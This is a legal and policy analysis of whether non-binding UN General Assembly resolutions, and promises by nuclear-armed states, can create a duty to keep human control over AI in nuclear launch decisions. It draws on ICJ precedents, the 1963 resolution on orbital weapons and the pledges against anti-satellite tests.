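The International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But according to its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence". The judges split seven to seven on these findings, and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

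### The same reasoning applied to the 2025 vote

Resolution 80/23 won a larger share of the vote than its 1961 predecessor. About 69% of participating states voted for it, compared with 54% in 1961, and nine voted against it, compared with twenty. But the Soviet Union supported the 1961 resolution, while none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the 2025 one. A court would give great weight to their refusal because they are the only states that can follow the rule.

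The wording is also weak evidence of existing law, because the Assembly demanded human control without saying that international law already requires it. In 1946, by contrast, the Assembly declared existing law when it affirmed that genocide "is a crime under international law". By the Court's 1996 reasoning, the Assembly's 2025 appeal for nuclear-weapon states to adopt policies on human control also suggests that it knew of no rule to cite.

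RSIS interprets the opposition more hopefully, as a sign that even a non-binding text can create expectations that the governments voting no wanted to avoid. This is a plausible account of the politics, though it fits Russia's objections better than the brief Western ones. It doesn't support the legal argument, because a state that votes against a text to avoid an expectation is clearly not accepting the text as law.

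American votes on related subjects have also been inconsistent. The United States supported the Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and voted against its 2025 successor. It did the same with the resolutions on military AI in general. Under the Commission's method, a state's conduct may count for less toward a general practice if it varies.

The case for a customary rule on human control is stronger in one respect than the case in 1996 for a rule against nuclear use. Many governments then believed that nuclear use was illegal, but the nuclear powers openly prepared for it. On human control, known practice already agrees with the proposed rule, since no nuclear-armed state says it lets software decide on a launch. The belief that the law requires human control is still missing. A government could supply some of that belief by stating that it regards human control over nuclear use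 as a legal duty.

The Security Council's December 2026 resolution on medical care came closer to such language in its sentence on what the law of armed conflict requires for lethal autonomous weapons. Four nuclear-armed states (China, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) voted for the resolution and so endorsed a statement about existing law. However, the Commission gives less weight to organs with few members than to the Assembly.

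It is unclear whether that sentence covers any nuclear system, because governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target by themselves. A retaliation system that fired missiles at targets officers had chosen years earlier would not identify or select its targets, so it would fall outside that definition.

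If a customary rule formed, a government could try to exempt itself as a "persistent objector". It would have to object clearly while the rule was forming and keep objecting. Russia and the Western powers have opposed particular texts but say they support the principle, so their record would be weak evidence of objection. If enough important states objected, though, no general rule would form.

### Whether a state's own promise can bind it

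A state's promise can create a legal duty without becoming customary law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice considered complaints by Australia and New Zealand about French atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The French president and ministers had said that France would move to underground testing. Although France had signed no agreement, the Court held that these statements bound it because the government had made them publicly and intended to be bound.

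Supporters of human control could argue that the promise France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022 is legally binding. The three states made it in writing to an international conference, and France repeated it for all three when it explained their votes in 2025, which supports the argument. However, they were describing a long-standing policy, and the International Court of Justice said in 1974 that it would interpret narrowly any statement by which a state limits its own freedom. In 1986 the Court refused to treat a remark to the press by Mali's president as binding. The 2022 promise lies somewhere between that remark and the French statements that the Court held binding in 1974. The Lima affirmation of 2024, in which the leaders affirmed a "need", is a weaker basis for the argument.

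A court is unlikely to settle the point. France withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in January 1974, during the Nuclear Tests case, and the United Kingdom excluded most disputes about nuclear weapons from its own acceptance in 2017.

The Court also reads promises together with their conditions. In 1996 it examined the nuclear powers' assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and found that those powers had reserved the right to use the weapons in certain circumstances and that nobody had objected. A government that promises human control "consistent with national security" would keep a similar exception, especially if other states did not object to the phrase.

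The promises could in theory form a narrower kind of customary law. The Commission recognises customary rules that apply only among a limited number of states, and the five permanent members could be such a group. They would still have to accept the practice as law among themselves, but their statements so far describe policy.

Nuclear-armed states acknowledge legal duties when they choose to. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all told the International Court of Justice in the 1996 nuclear weapons case that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons. A lawyer could argue from this that a commander cannot obey that law if a machine makes the launch decision, but the United States has already rejected the equivalent argument for autonomous weapons.

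### Nuclear weapons in orbit and the 1961 declaration

On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. It did so without a vote because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the substance. The Kennedy administration had said in 1962 that it had no plans to put such weapons into orbit, and in September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister proposed an understanding with the United States. In the resolution, the Assembly welcomed both governments' stated intention. Negotiators used very similar wording in the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which made the promise binding.

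The 1963 resolution itself probably did not stop any state from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. An orbiting warhead would have been harder to aim, maintain and control than one on a missile in the ground, so neither superpower was giving up much. But the resolution put a private understanding on public record and gave other states a text to support when a treaty was not yet possible.

The restraint held although neither the resolution nor the treaty provided for inspecting satellites before launch, which is encouraging for a rule on software that nobody can inspect. But the restraint also had a gap. From the late 1960s until the early 1980s, the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth in low orbit. American officials accepted that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit and the tests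 carried no nuclear weapon. A promise that covers only the "decision" to use nuclear weapons could leave engineers a similar gap.

Most governments still support the rule on weapons in orbit. Only Iran, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against the Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject, according to the United Nations. If the American accusations about a Russian anti-satellite weapon are right, the next few years may show whether the rule still restrains Russia.

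On 24 November 1961, the UN General Assembly declared any use of nuclear weapons a crime against mankind and civilisation, over the opposition of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also asked governments to consider a convention banning such use. Judge Shigeru Oda's dissent (International Court of Justice, 1996) reviewed the "unsuccessful efforts over a long period" to obtain one, including resolutions from 1982 to 1995. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Some scholars think that repeated condemnation strengthened a taboo that has restrained leaders. This is possible, but fear of retaliation would also explain much of that restraint.

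Ten days after that vote, the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers supported it because it would restrict other states more than themselves, and it led to the NPT in 1968. The Assembly's membership had not changed in ten days, so the different outcomes must be due to what each text would have required of the powers that had to carry it out.

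### A pledge against anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind, and Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and others followed within months. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same promise. By the end of 2023 almost forty had done so.

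The pledge spread quickly, but mostly among countries that had never carried out such a test. Only the United States, China, India and Russia have done so, and the last three did not join. None of the four is known to have carried out another test in the three years after the American announcement. But the previous tests were in 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021, so a three-year gap could easily have occurred without the pledge.

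Anyone with a good radar could detect a broken pledge from the debris. The United States also gave up something it had done itself, which put it in a position to ask others to follow. A nuclear-armed state that wanted a similar effect on AI would have to announce a specific limit, such as never fielding a system that can send a launch order without a person's approval, even if an attack has killed the leadership.

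These cases suggest that the Assembly has the most influence when the states able to break a rule, or at least one leading power, have already accepted it, and when the rule takes away little that they value. Being able to detect a breach helps but was not essential in 1963. The promise to keep people in charge of the launch decision resembles the promise on orbital weapons, since most nuclear-armed states would gain little by automating the launch. AI in early warning is more like nuclear deterrence in 1961, because armed forces want it, so a resolution against it would probably change little.

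The order of events was also less favourable in 2025 than in 1963. The Lima affirmation could have served as the great-power understanding, but the Assembly quoted it and then demanded much more than Biden and Xi had accepted. A text that only welcomed the affirmation would have followed the 1963 model more closely. Adopting such a text without a vote would be difficult in today's Assembly. In 2025 the First Committee passed only 14 of its 63 texts without a vote, according to the United Nations.

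### Changes in conduct since December 2025

Outsiders cannot inspect nuclear command systems, so evidence that non-binding statements affect them would have to come from documents and spending. The table compares the signs one would look for with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Sign | What would suggest an effect | What has happened since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | A promise that goes further than the state's earlier ones | India and Russia made statements on human control; the United States restated its policy in different words |
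| National law | A duty backed by a spending ban or compulsory reports | No nuclear-armed state has announced one; the US policy provision dates from December 2024 |
| Procurement rules | Contracts that require a human step, or access to unfiltered sensor data | No published rule specific to nuclear command |
| Budgets | Money for independent testing, or for exercises with planted software errors | No published amount for either purpose |
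| Operations | Officers removing or delaying an automated function | No known case |

Only the first row shows any movement. India's statement to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 is the most interesting, because the Assembly had not asked India to publish its policies. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, citing the primacy of political control and the early stage of the country's defence AI industry. India had also told the First Committee in October 2025, before the vote, that human judgement and oversight are essential in military uses of AI. Its conduct is therefore consistent with the resolution, but is not evidence that the resolution caused it.

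Russia's statement is harder to explain as habit, because the resolution's sponsors could not cite an earlier Russian promise. But the statement does not require Russia to change any of its systems.

In the United States, the use of AI has continued to grow. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command said that advanced AI could provide "decision advantage" and allow closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. The Arms Control Association quotes a March 2026 statement in which his successor linked the command's use of AI to a Pentagon initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce. This growth does not breach the Assembly's demand, which allows AI under human control and oversight. But nothing in the two statements suggests that the Assembly's vote, which took place between them, slowed the command down or led it to add safeguards.

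One year is a short time to expect more. American officials start work on a budget more than a year before the money becomes available, so the request for fiscal year 2028, due in early 2027, is the first they could have prepared entirely after the Assembly's vote. Funding in that request for independent tests of warning software would be better evidence than another speech that non-binding statements change what states do. The evidence would be stronger still if officials cited their promise of human control as the reason for the spending.
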